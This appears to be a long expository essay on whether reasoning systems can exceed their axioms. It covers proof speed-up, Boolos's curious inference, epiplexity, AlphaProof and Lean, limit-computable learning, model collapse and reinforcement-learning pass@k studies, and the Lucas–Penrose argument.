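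Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, distinguishes theorems that have a proof from those with a proof that someone could write down or a computer could check. No computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof in first-order logic. If one did, a program could decide whether any given sentence is provable by checking every possible proof up to that bound, but no program can decide this. The same is true of Peano arithmetic, so some of its fairly short theorems have no proof that anyone could write down.

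A sentence similar to Gödel's gives an example. Let S be the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If PA had such a proof, S would be false, and PA could refute S by checking that proof, so PA would be inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, S is true. PA can also prove S by checking that no string with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of S. But because S is true, any proof of it in PA has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom allows a proof of ordinary length, because the argument that S is true uses only the consistency of PA.

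*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) describes a less artificial family of examples. For each n, PA proves the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols". Friedman and Pudlak showed that the length of these proofs grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. In a suitable version of arithmetic, the shortest proof has at least about n/(log n)² symbols. For n = 10¹⁰⁰, this is far too long to write out, yet the sentence follows from Con(PA) in a few lines. Adding Con(PA) therefore gives a system new theorems and also makes some of PA's own theorems provable in practice for the first time.

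In 1936 Gödel had announced a general result of this kind, now called the speed-up theorem. It compares levels of arithmetic, starting with PA, then second-order arithmetic, then third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of sets of numbers, and so on. The theorem is that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, each level has some theorem that can be proved in n steps at the next level up but needs more than f(n) steps at its own level.

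Gödel never published a proof. In 1952, Andrzej Mostowski proved a version that counts symbols instead of steps, as did Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* (1971). Buss, in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994), gave the first publicly known proof of the version that counts steps, for the usual language of arithmetic. He proved a stronger form, in which a series of theorems all have proofs within some fixed number of steps at the higher level, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them at the lower level.

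If we count symbols, even a single new axiom can shorten proofs by more than any computable function allows. The argument for Con(PA) is short:

1. For every sentence φ, PA + Con(PA) proves "Con(PA) or φ" in two lines.
2. PA alone proves "Con(PA) or φ" exactly when PA + ¬Con(PA) proves φ.
3. Suppose there were a computable function f such that whenever a theorem of PA has a proof of n symbols in PA + Con(PA), it has one of at most f(n) symbols in PA. A program could then decide whether PA + ¬Con(PA) proves φ. It would write out the two-line proof of "Con(PA) or φ", count its symbols, and check every PA proof up to the limit given by f.
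4. But PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic (Q), so no program can decide which sentences it proves. No such f exists.

The same argument works for any axiom that PA does not already prove, including false ones. Adding ¬Con(PA), for example, also shortens the proofs of some of PA's theorems, with no computable bound on the speedup. Shorter proofs are a reason to want an axiom but don't show that it is true, so a system that adopted axioms for this reason alone could end up proving falsehoods.

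### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos published a striking example of speed-up in 1987. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets it out in full. There are five premises, where s is a function of one argument, f is a function of two, and D is a property:

- f(n, 1) = s(1)
- f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))
- f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))
- 1 has property D
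- if x has property D, so does s(x)

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D, with 5 as an abbreviation for s(s(s(s(1)))).

If s is read as adding 1 to a positive whole number, then f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of four twos, f(3, 4), is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger still.

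The inference is valid in first-order logic, and the obvious proof is simple but too long for anyone ever to finish writing. It uses the equations to work out f(5, 5) as a string of s's in front of 1, then applies the last premise once for each s. First-order logic offers no shortcut, since Boolos showed that any derivation in a standard textbook system has at least f(4, 4) symbols. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound of the order of f(5, 5) for systems without the cut rule, which lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) adds that lemmas would not make the first-order proof feasible, because the lemma it needs is about all properties and cannot be stated in first-order logic.

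Second-order logic can state it, and the proof then takes only a page or two. It uses the comprehension principle, by which every condition that the language can express determines a set. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains s(x) whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof, in Ketland's version, goes like this:

1. N is itself inductive, so it contains 5.
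2. The things with property D form an inductive set, by the last two premises, so everything in N has property D.
3. If x is in N, so is f(1, x). This is true for x = 1, because f(1, 1) = s(1). If it is true for x, it is true for s(x), because f(1, s(x)) just adds two more s's.
4. Suppose that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. Then the same is true of s(n). It is true for x = 1, because f(s(n), 1) = s(1). If f(s(n), x) is in N, then so is f(s(n), s(x)), because it equals f(n, f(s(n), x)).
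5. By induction, f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are. So f(5, 5) is in N and has property D.

The proof never calculates f(5, 5). Ketland divides the proof into fourteen lemmas, and Isabelle, a program for checking formal proofs, verifies each one quickly.

A first-order reasoner can use the shortcut if it is willing to change its theory by treating sets as additional objects and adopting comprehension as a scheme of axioms about them. The conclusion about f(5, 5) already followed from the five premises, but no physically possible reasoner could have derived it from those premises alone by first-order steps. With the new axioms, a student can derive it in an afternoon. A defender of the argument against self-improvement might insist that only the length of the proof has changed, but that length determines whether any reasoner that will ever exist can reach the conclusion.

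Benzmüller and colleagues gave Boolos's problem to several automated provers for higher-order logic, which allows quantifying over properties, but none could find the short proof unaided. Once the researchers supplied two short definitions, one for inductive sets and one for the condition that f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set, several provers found the lemmas and the proof by themselves. With the two definitions merged into one, a prover called E found the proof in a few milliseconds. Machines could easily do most of what Boolos had worked out by ingenuity, but a human still had to supply a useful concept.

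In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, which Buss quotes, Gödel asked how fast a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. Trying all the strings takes time that grows exponentially with n. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², Gödel wrote, a machine could take over all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up the axioms. He thought such slow growth was entirely possible. Buss argues against it because mathematical discovery seems to be hard even for people and machines working together, and some of the difficulty takes the form of questions like Gödel's. His argument is plausible but isn't a proof. The lower bounds proved so far are only about proportional to n, so they don't rule out enormous improvements in search.

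### AlphaZero before and after self-play

Better search can also greatly improve a system's abilities without new axioms. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and a learning algorithm. Chess is finite, so its rules determine whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. In that sense the rules already imply which moves are good, but working out the result for the opening position is far beyond any computer.

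If a fixed seed supplies the random numbers, AlphaZero after one game of self-play has nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity as AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games, since only the number of games has to change and 10²⁰ takes just 67 bits to write. Yet the first version plays almost at random, while the second would beat any human. More self-play would eventually turn the first version into the second, but someone who wants a strong opponent this afternoon can't use the first in its place.

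*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero as an example of what standard theories of information miss. The game's rules and the algorithm are simple to describe, but after thousands of hours of training on specialised chips, the neural network contains megabytes of learned numbers. Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories both seem to imply that it has learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues blame the assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited time to compute.

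### Epiplexity

Their alternative divides the information in data into structure that an observer can learn and apparent randomness that it cannot. Take a random source of data X and a time limit T. Among all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data and generate samples within the limit, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E[log₂ 1/P(X)] is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. Then

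- the epiplexity of X is S_T(X) = |P*|
- the time-bounded entropy of X is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

A million coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program is short and gives every string the same probability. A string of alternating 0s and 1s is low in both. Data with many regularities that take a long program to describe has high epiplexity.

Computation can create information for an observer with limited time. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast program can tell from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's ordinary entropy is still at most 256 bits, because an observer with unlimited time could try every seed. For an observer limited to fast programs, its entropy is close to a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove this assuming that such generators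 exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. However, the generator adds only apparent randomness and almost no epiplexity.

For structure, they rely mainly on an experiment with cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value that depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three values, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained neural networks of the kind used in language models to predict the final row from the first. They did this with three rules:

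| Rule | How training went | Apparent randomness | Learned structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | quickly reached the best possible predictions | low | low |
| 30 | made no progress | high | low |
| 54 | kept improving slowly with more computation | medium | high |

The three rules have equally long descriptions and take the same amount of computation to run, yet one produced simple data, one produced what looked like noise, and one gave the networks a lot to learn. The researchers used the record of a network's training to estimate how much it had learned, roughly by adding up how far its earlier errors exceeded its final level of error. A more rigorous method gave smaller values but usually ranked datasets in a similar order.

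The experiment does not quite match the definition, which covers every program within the time limit. A short program that ran rule 30 for 48 steps would predict the final row perfectly with 3,072 table look-ups, far less work than a large neural network does. By the definition, rule 30's output therefore has very little apparent randomness once the starting row is known. Finzi and colleagues tested only neural networks because searching through all programs is infeasible. Their results show what neural networks extract from the data, which is what matters to someone training them, but another kind of learner might do much better.

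The theory is also weaker than the experiments on how fast epiplexity grows. Finzi and colleagues prove, again under a cryptographic assumption, that for some sources epiplexity grows with the length n of the data, but they can guarantee growth of only about log n. They also warn that epiplexity does not measure whether the learned structure is useful for a particular task. So the theory offers a way to describe what AlphaZero gained from self-play, but it does not guarantee that a system will gain anything useful from further computation.

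In a second experiment, with records of online chess games, the order of the data also mattered. Some networks saw the moves followed by the final board, while others saw the final board first and had to predict the moves. The second task was harder, but the networks trained on it learned more structure when given enough computation. A system can thus learn more from facts it already has by rearranging them, although the rearrangement adds almost nothing to their Kolmogorov complexity.

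### Machine proofs and a fixed checker

In chess, AlphaZero's judgments are estimates and can be wrong. Mathematics allows a stricter version of the same arrangement, in which a learning system proposes proofs and a separate program with fixed rules checks them. Lean is a widely used proof checker. Its kernel, a relatively small part of the code, checks every step of a proof against Lean's built-in logic and a few axioms. Users can list the axioms that any theorem depends on.

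Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, a system that combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. AlphaProof practised on a large collection of problems, and each proof that Lean accepted helped train it for harder ones. In July DeepMind announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some of the solutions took up to three days, much longer than contestants get. The organisers already had solutions, so the theorems were not new, but AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself. Training enlarged the set of theorems that AlphaProof could prove in a few days without changing Lean's axioms.

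The same check applies to a theorem nobody has proved before. A reader doesn't have to trust the system that found the proof, or even understand how it works. But the check shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to make sure that this statement matches the original problem, because Lean cannot detect a mistake in the translation.

The original argument is right that every theorem AlphaProof finds in this way already followed from Lean's axioms, and that if those axioms are consistent, no amount of training will produce a Lean proof of their consistency. But a reasoner confined to those axioms will not run out of theorems to discover. No computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof, so however fast a system becomes and whatever methods it acquires, there will always be short statements that follow from its axioms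 but that it has no time to prove. Adding stronger axioms brings some of these statements within reach, but the larger theory also has theorems that the system has no time to prove.

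## Observation and the correction of mistakes

The closure argument is about a reasoner that starts with some axioms, gets no new information and never withdraws a conclusion. Few reasoners are like that. A chemist reads instruments, and a mathematician who finds a gap in a proof withdraws the theorem. Observation clearly extends what a reasoner can conclude about the world. It helps much less in mathematics, where the larger gain comes from being willing to withdraw conclusions.

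### What observation adds

Suppose a system that reasons in PA controls a chemical plant and reads a thermometer in a tank. It concludes that the tank is at 80 °C. PA alone could not prove this, because it implies nothing about tanks. The reading works like an axiom added from outside, which can enlarge the set of statements the system can derive. So the claim that a reasoner cannot exceed its axioms is false for empirical conclusions if the reasoner has a sensor.

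Even if the program already contained its response to every possible reading, it could not work out the tank's actual temperature from those responses. Yudkowsky notes in *Complexity and Intelligence* that a closed system with unlimited memory could write out every sensory experience it might have within some number of steps, along with its reaction to each. The list would include a reaction to 80 °C and another to 20 °C, with nothing to indicate which temperature is correct.

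Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that if two situations look the same to a system but require different answers, no rule gets both right, whether or not a program can compute the rule. Suppose a person privately chooses 0 or 1 and the system has to return that number. The system cannot guarantee the right number by reasoning alone, but a single truthful message from the person is enough, and the system never needs to consult them again.

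Information theory puts a number on what reasoning cannot supply. Let M be an unknown fact, D the system's observations, B its background information and Y anything it computes from D and B. With I for the average number of bits that one thing carries about another, the data-processing inequality is

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B).

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) uses a mark hidden at a random position in a record to illustrate the effect of looking further. If there are eight positions, finding the mark takes 3 bits of information. Looking at four of them supplies 2 bits on average, since half the time the system finds the mark (3 bits) and half the time it rules out four positions (1 bit). Any remaining information has to come from looking at the other positions, because thinking longer about the first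 four supplies none.

### A light in the sky

Mathematics is a harder case, because arithmetical truths are the same in every situation the reasoner might be in. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes on or off to show whether each program in a sequence halts. No closed system can work out all these answers, so a system that watched the light and believed it would seem to have escaped that limit.

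He objects that the system cannot tell just by looking that the flashes are correct answers. Someone must have built it to trust the light, and the light must happen to be right. He adds that no such light exists in a universe with computable laws, because a program could simulate that universe, light included, and so solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The system could only partly test the light. When the light signals that a program halts, running the program will eventually confirm a correct answer. When it signals that a program runs forever, running the program may expose a mistake but can never confirm the answer. Even if the light has been right in a million cases the system could check, expecting it to be right about the next one is an inductive inference. The system will make this inference only if it is already disposed to learn from track records, and the light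 cannot supply that disposition.

A system that saw a proof written in the sky could check it without trusting whoever wrote it. But the system could also have found the proof by searching through all strings of symbols, so seeing it saves time but doesn't add to the theorems the system can prove. The time saved may still matter most, as it did for the automated provers that needed two definitions from humans to find the short proof of Boolos's inference.

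Even a truthful light has less effect if it stops flashing. Lu shows that a fixed, finite record of answers never lets a system solve, for all inputs, a problem that no program could solve without the record, because a programmer could have written the record into the code. But a finite record can settle single questions. For example, a system that trusts the light would learn whether PA is consistent from one truthful flash about the program that searches PA for a contradiction, even though PA does not prove its own consistency.

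Yudkowsky concludes that opening a system to the world does very little for its mathematics, unless the world is magic and the system started out with faith that it is. That seems right about the ability to answer every question of some kind. It is less clear for individual truths, which a system might have good reason to believe without a proof. His own account allows such reasons. In the civilisation he imagines inside a 400-bit program, the first intelligent beings trust PA because it has never produced a contradiction, and evolution gave them the habit of relying on what has worked. They therefore believe something about PA that PA does not prove, even though no information entered their universe from outside.

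### Evidence for an axiom

Gödel defended a similar kind of support for axioms in his 1947 essay on Cantor's continuum problem, which asks how many points there are on a line. Some axioms seem evident once we understand the concepts in them. Gödel thought we could accept others because of their consequences, especially those that we could otherwise prove only by much longer proofs. If an axiom had enough consequences of this kind and solved enough problems, he thought we should accept it as we accept a well-established physical theory, even if it was not evident in itself.

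The consequences are proofs and calculations, which a closed system can carry out for itself, so it does not have to observe anything outside itself, such as a light in the sky. It does need a rule for accepting sentences on evidence short of proof. With such a rule, a system that started with PA could search for a contradiction in PA, find none, and adopt Con(PA). It could then do the same for a stronger theory. Gödel and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less than they first appear to, since both base support on how well something has worked.

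The evidence is weaker than in physics in one respect, because some false axioms never lead to a false prediction. PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA) is consistent and, like PA itself, proves the correct result of every calculation, so no calculation will ever refute the axiom. The only evidence against it is that nobody has found a proof of a contradiction in PA, and the axiom puts no bound on how long such a proof would be. By contrast, a single derivation of 0 = 1 in PA would refute Con(PA). Nobody has found one so far, which is a reason to prefer Con(PA), though not a conclusive one.

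Evidence of this kind can also mislead. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on a system of logic that he published in 1893, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from one of its axioms. A reasoner that adopts axioms on evidence therefore needs a way to give them up.

### Programs that take back their answers

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied programs that give an answer at once, keep working, and may replace the answer later. A question is computable in the limit if some program changes its answer only a finite number of times before settling on the right one. The program does not have to indicate that it has settled.

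A program goes through a list of all sentences of the form "every number has property P", where P is a property that a calculation can check. At step n it starts to assert the nth sentence. It also tests the numbers up to n in every sentence it still asserts, and withdraws any sentence for which it finds a counterexample.

The program withdraws a sentence on the list only when it finds a counterexample, and it eventually finds one for every false sentence. So the sentences it never withdraws are exactly the true ones. They include Con(PA), Con(ZFC) if ZFC is consistent, and Goldbach's conjecture if that is true. No sound theory whose axioms a program can recognise proves all of them, because the theory's own Gödel sentence is true and has the same form as the sentences on the list. The theorem that limits a closed system's whole procedure does not apply here, because no program can list the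 sentences that this one never withdraws.

However, the program has no general way to determine which of its assertions it will later retract. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. It first fails at n = 906,150,257. Until it checked that number, the program would assert both Pólya's conjecture and Goldbach's, with nothing to distinguish them. For any finite set of sentences, there is a step after which the program is right about all of them, but no program can calculate such a step in every case.

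The program has not become a good mathematician either. It has no ideas, and its list today would show only that it had not yet found certain counterexamples. Its final list is also limited, since PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem even with every sentence on that list added as an axiom.

The same method can find the Kolmogorov complexity K(w) of every string w in the limit, even though, by Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, a theory T cannot prove "K(w) > L" for any w once L is large enough. The program's first estimate is the length of a program that quotes w. It then runs all shorter programs in parallel and lowers its estimate whenever one of them prints w and halts. There are only finitely many shorter programs, so the estimate eventually reaches K(w) and stays there. Schubert proves a general result of this kind in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*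 (1974). Finding a shortest program that fits a finite list of inputs and outputs is impossible for a program that must stop with the answer, but possible in the limit.

Gold used the idea as a model of learning from observation. A learner sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and after each one guesses a program for f. Suppose the learner has a list of programs that all halt on every input, one of which computes f. Each time, it can guess the first program on the list that agrees with the values so far. Every wrong program ahead of the right one eventually disagrees with an observed value, so the learner settles on a correct program after finitely many changes. But Gold also proved that no learner succeeds for every function that an always-halting program can compute, so a learner that revises its guesses in response to evidence is still limited by the hypotheses it starts with.

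### The limit lemma

In 1959, Joseph Shoenfield published the limit lemma, which describes the questions that trial and error can answer. A yes-or-no question about numbers is computable in the limit if and only if a program could answer it with the help of a device that solves the halting problem.

Suppose first that we have a trial-and-error program and a device that determines whether any given program halts. We can use the device to check whether the trial-and-error program's answer will ever change after step 0, then after step 1, and so on, because a program that searches for a later change halts exactly when it finds one. When we reach a step after which the answer will never change, we take the answer at that step.

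Suppose instead that we have a program that relies on the device. We can replace the device with guesses. Whenever the program would query the device about whether a computation halts, we answer "yes" if the computation has halted within t steps and "no" otherwise. With the real device, the program makes only finitely many queries. Once t is large enough, our answers to all of these queries are right, and the output no longer changes.

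Trial and error can even produce a complete theory. In 1975 Robert Jeroslow studied "experimental logics", systems whose axioms and rules may change over time and whose theorems are the sentences they keep from some point on. One such system goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. It asserts each sentence unless it has found a contradiction between that sentence, PA and its choices for earlier sentences, in which case it asserts the negation. Each choice changes only finitely often. If PA is consistent, the system ends up with a consistent theory that contains PA and settles every sentence.

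This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because no program can recognise the axioms of the final theory. But the final theory need not be true. If ¬Con(PA) comes first in the list, the system will assert it forever, since adding it causes no contradiction. No other trial-and-error program can settle on the right answer for every sentence of arithmetic either. A device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs cannot solve it for programs that use the device, and arithmetic can express this harder problem.

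Repeating the limit can settle more questions. Schubert suggests imagining an endlessly growing community of trial-and-error machines. If the question is whether there are infinitely many twin primes, the nth machine starts by outputting "no" and changes to "yes" if it finds a pair above n. If there are infinitely many pairs, every machine eventually outputs "yes". If there is a last pair, every machine from some n on outputs "no" forever. Either way, all but finitely many machines settle on the right answer. This resembles Hall's picture of a scientific community that outgrows its members. However, an observer who sees a thousand machines output "no" still cannot tell whether they have searched far enough.

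Turing described the trade-off in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", he said, adding that several theorems show almost exactly this. He also pointed out that the theorems place no limit on how much intelligence a machine might show if it is not expected to be infallible. The trial-and-error programs support him, since they settle on truths that any sound closed system must leave out. But fallibility is not an achievement in itself, since a program that prints every sentence of arithmetic, true or false, is as fallible as a program can be.

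### Knowing when the answer is final

Lu applies these results to agents that rewrite themselves. The model starts with a resource A that answers questions, such as a database or another machine. The "layer" of A is the set of all yes-or-no problems that some program could solve with access to A. If a program could compute everything A contributes, the layer is the set of computable problems.

The central theorem is about self-revising systems that carry out their revisions by programs with access to A. If such a system always stops with the right answer to some problem, then the problem lies in A's layer. This holds even if the system rewrites its solver, its evaluator and the procedure that proposes revisions, any finite number of times for each input, because one program with access to A can simulate the whole process. The proof extends the simulation argument for closed systems to systems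 that consult something outside themselves.

An agent can still improve enormously while staying in one layer. In Lu's example, an agent has a slow method for some computable problem and builds up a table of answers. The range of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit, while the problem stays in the same layer. Connecting an unchanged program to a better source of answers, however, can move it to a higher layer.

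By the limit lemma, trial and error can solve problems one layer up, those that require a solution to the halting problem for programs that use A. But the system cannot always tell when it has reached the right answer. If it could, it would be solving the problem within A's own layer. Lu proves that no program with access to A can find, for every convergent series of guesses, a stage after which the guess never changes, even if the guess in each series changes at most once. The counterexample is the series that guesses "never halts" until the program in question halts. A rule such as "stop after ten unchanged guesses" may work well in practice, but the theorem still applies because the rule is a program.

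A second result concerns learning from a teacher. In a simple case, a box has three switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of the connected switches are on. The learner does not know which switches are connected. There are eight possibilities, so in the worst case it needs at least three yes-or-no answers, which it can get by turning on each switch alone. It can then predict the lamp for every setting. Lu proves more generally that, in the worst case, the learner needs as many questions as there are independent features. Letting the learner rewrite its method of choosing questions does not reduce this number.

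However, to certify that its learning is complete, the learner has to know that it has tested every independent feature. Suppose the only feature is 1 at input n if a certain program halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. If the program never halts, the feature is always 0 and there is nothing to learn. If it halts, the learner needs one answer. Deciding which case holds for any given program means solving the halting problem, so certifying that the learning is complete can require the next layer up, although the learning itself does not.

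Lu's experiments are a reason for caution about self-revision. After a change in the kind of questions the learner faced, a program that revised its own query strategy could determine the answers to about 50% of inputs. A simple greedy method reached 53% in about a ninth of the time.

### Models that learn from their own output

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers can train a new model on text that an older one produced, which raises the question of whether such a chain could keep improving by itself. Zenil and colleagues show that imitation alone provides no direction for improvement. Let Q be the old model's distribution over texts and R the new one's. The average training loss is

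H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) does not depend on the new model and D(Q‖R) measures how far R departs from Q. The loss is smallest when R = Q, so a perfect student is a copy of its teacher.

Real training uses finite samples, which makes things worse. In a simple model, each generation draws N samples from the last one and takes their frequencies as its new probabilities. The chance that two random outputs differ, which is one measure of diversity, then falls on average to 1 − 1/N of its previous value with each generation. With N = 1,000, about 37% of the original diversity remains after a thousand generations. This calculation covers repeated sampling, not neural networks in general, but it shows one way such a chain can degenerate.

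Now let each generation take a share αₜ of its distribution from a fixed outside source P and the rest from its predecessor:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

The original difference from P then shrinks by the factor (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁)…(1 − αₜ₋₁) after t generations. Part of it remains forever only if the outside source's shares have a finite sum. Zenil and colleagues therefore correct as too strong the expectation that the source loses its influence whenever its share falls towards zero. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fall to zero, but their sum is infinite, so the difference disappears in the limit. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and half of the original difference remains.

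The theorem does not cover every system that generates its own training data. Zenil and colleagues exempt systems with an independent standard of success, such as self-play under the fixed rules of chess, proofs that a sound checker accepts, and code that developers time on a trusted benchmark. Such a system may generate almost all its data, but it does not decide what counts as success. They consider open-ended improvement a harder problem, since the evaluator may also have to change. Their title claims that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models. That claim is broader than the theorem supports. They also accept that some recent systems from leading developers are no longer purely statistical, because they combine language models with symbolic methods.

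### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards falls under that exemption. A model attempts problems, an automatic checker rewards correct answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

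Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. They tested mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

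An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose that the original model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, and that after training it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 60%, but pass@256 falls from about 99% to 60%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 such problems and used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them. On a 2024 competition for strong high-school students, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The original model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though this test used only two problems. Training on worked solutions from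 a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

Later in 2025, *ProRL*, a study by Nvidia researchers, reported a different result. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, over 2,000 steps, on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. After training, the model solved some problems that the original had failed on every sampled attempt. This counts against a general rule that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model. It doesn't refute the findings of Yue and colleagues about the models they tested, and they had left open whether more training would change the outcome.

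*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Since the teacher supplies outside information, the result is compatible with the finding that models gain new abilities from stronger ones. The result does not show how much a model could gain from a checker alone.

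These limits differ in kind from limits on proof. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every string some probability, however small, so in principle it could produce any proof that fits within its maximum length. If the chance of a correct proof is one in a billion per attempt, 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. Training that raised the chance to one in two would create an ability that nobody could have used before, even though the proof was always a possible output. Better training methods may move the limit on what a model can prove in practice, which pass@256 estimates only roughly. But no training method can make a model produce a proof that does not exist, such as one of Con(PA) from the axioms of PA.

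## Whether human minds have fixed axioms

The argument against self-improvement is meant to cover people as well as machines. It implies that someone with a faster brain or a better memory would reach the same conclusions sooner, but no new ones. This assumes that a human mind has fixed axioms, but nobody has found such axioms. Mathematicians have changed the axioms they write down several times, and *Gödel's Theorem* points out that deduction from axioms is not a common way of reasoning in the sciences.

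A person asserts only finitely many sentences in a lifetime, and a program could print them all, so in that sense a machine can match anyone. The debate is therefore about an idealised mind with unlimited time and memory. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) narrows the question to whether the mathematical statements such a mind could prove are exactly the theorems of some formal theory. If they are, the mind has fixed axioms in the relevant sense, even if nobody could write them down.

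### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel addressed this question in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951, which according to *The Ethics of Logic* appeared in print only in 1995. He argued that at least one of these statements is true:

- The human mind surpasses every machine, even within pure mathematics.
- There are problems about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations that the human mind can never solve.

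Koellner's version of the argument uses K for the set of statements the idealised mind can prove, and assumes that K contains only truths. Suppose the first statement is false, so that K is the set of theorems of some theory F. Then F is sound, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem it does not prove some truth of arithmetic. The mind cannot prove this truth either, because it proves only what F proves, and it cannot prove the negation, because the negation is false. Deciding the statement is therefore a problem the mind can never solve. This is the theorem about a system's whole procedure, applied to an idealised person instead of a program.

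Gödel believed the first statement and rejected the second, but he did not claim to have proved either choice. He expected a proof that the mind is not a machine once someone had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. He also said that if the mind were a machine, it would be unable to understand its own workings completely and would mistake this inability for a lack of limits. A mathematician's feeling that there is always another axiom to discover is therefore weak evidence against fixed axioms.

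### Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed to prove that the mind is not a machine. The philosopher's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A machine applies fixed rules to fixed starting assumptions, so the sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some theory.
2. If that theory is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it does not prove its own Gödel sentence.
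3. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the Gödel sentence is true.
4. For every such machine, there is therefore something that a mind can do and the machine cannot, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Someone could improve the machine by adding its Gödel sentence as an axiom, or what Lucas calls a "Gödelizing operator", which supplies one such sentence after another. Lucas replies that the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence, which a mind can again see is true. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name a particular machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

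The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He also inferred that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

The standard reply is that the third step claims too much. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the theory is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. To assert the Gödel sentence itself, we also have to know that the theory is consistent. Putnam made this reply in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument. The philosophers Paul Benacerraf and Stewart Shapiro and the logician Feferman later raised it against Lucas or Penrose.

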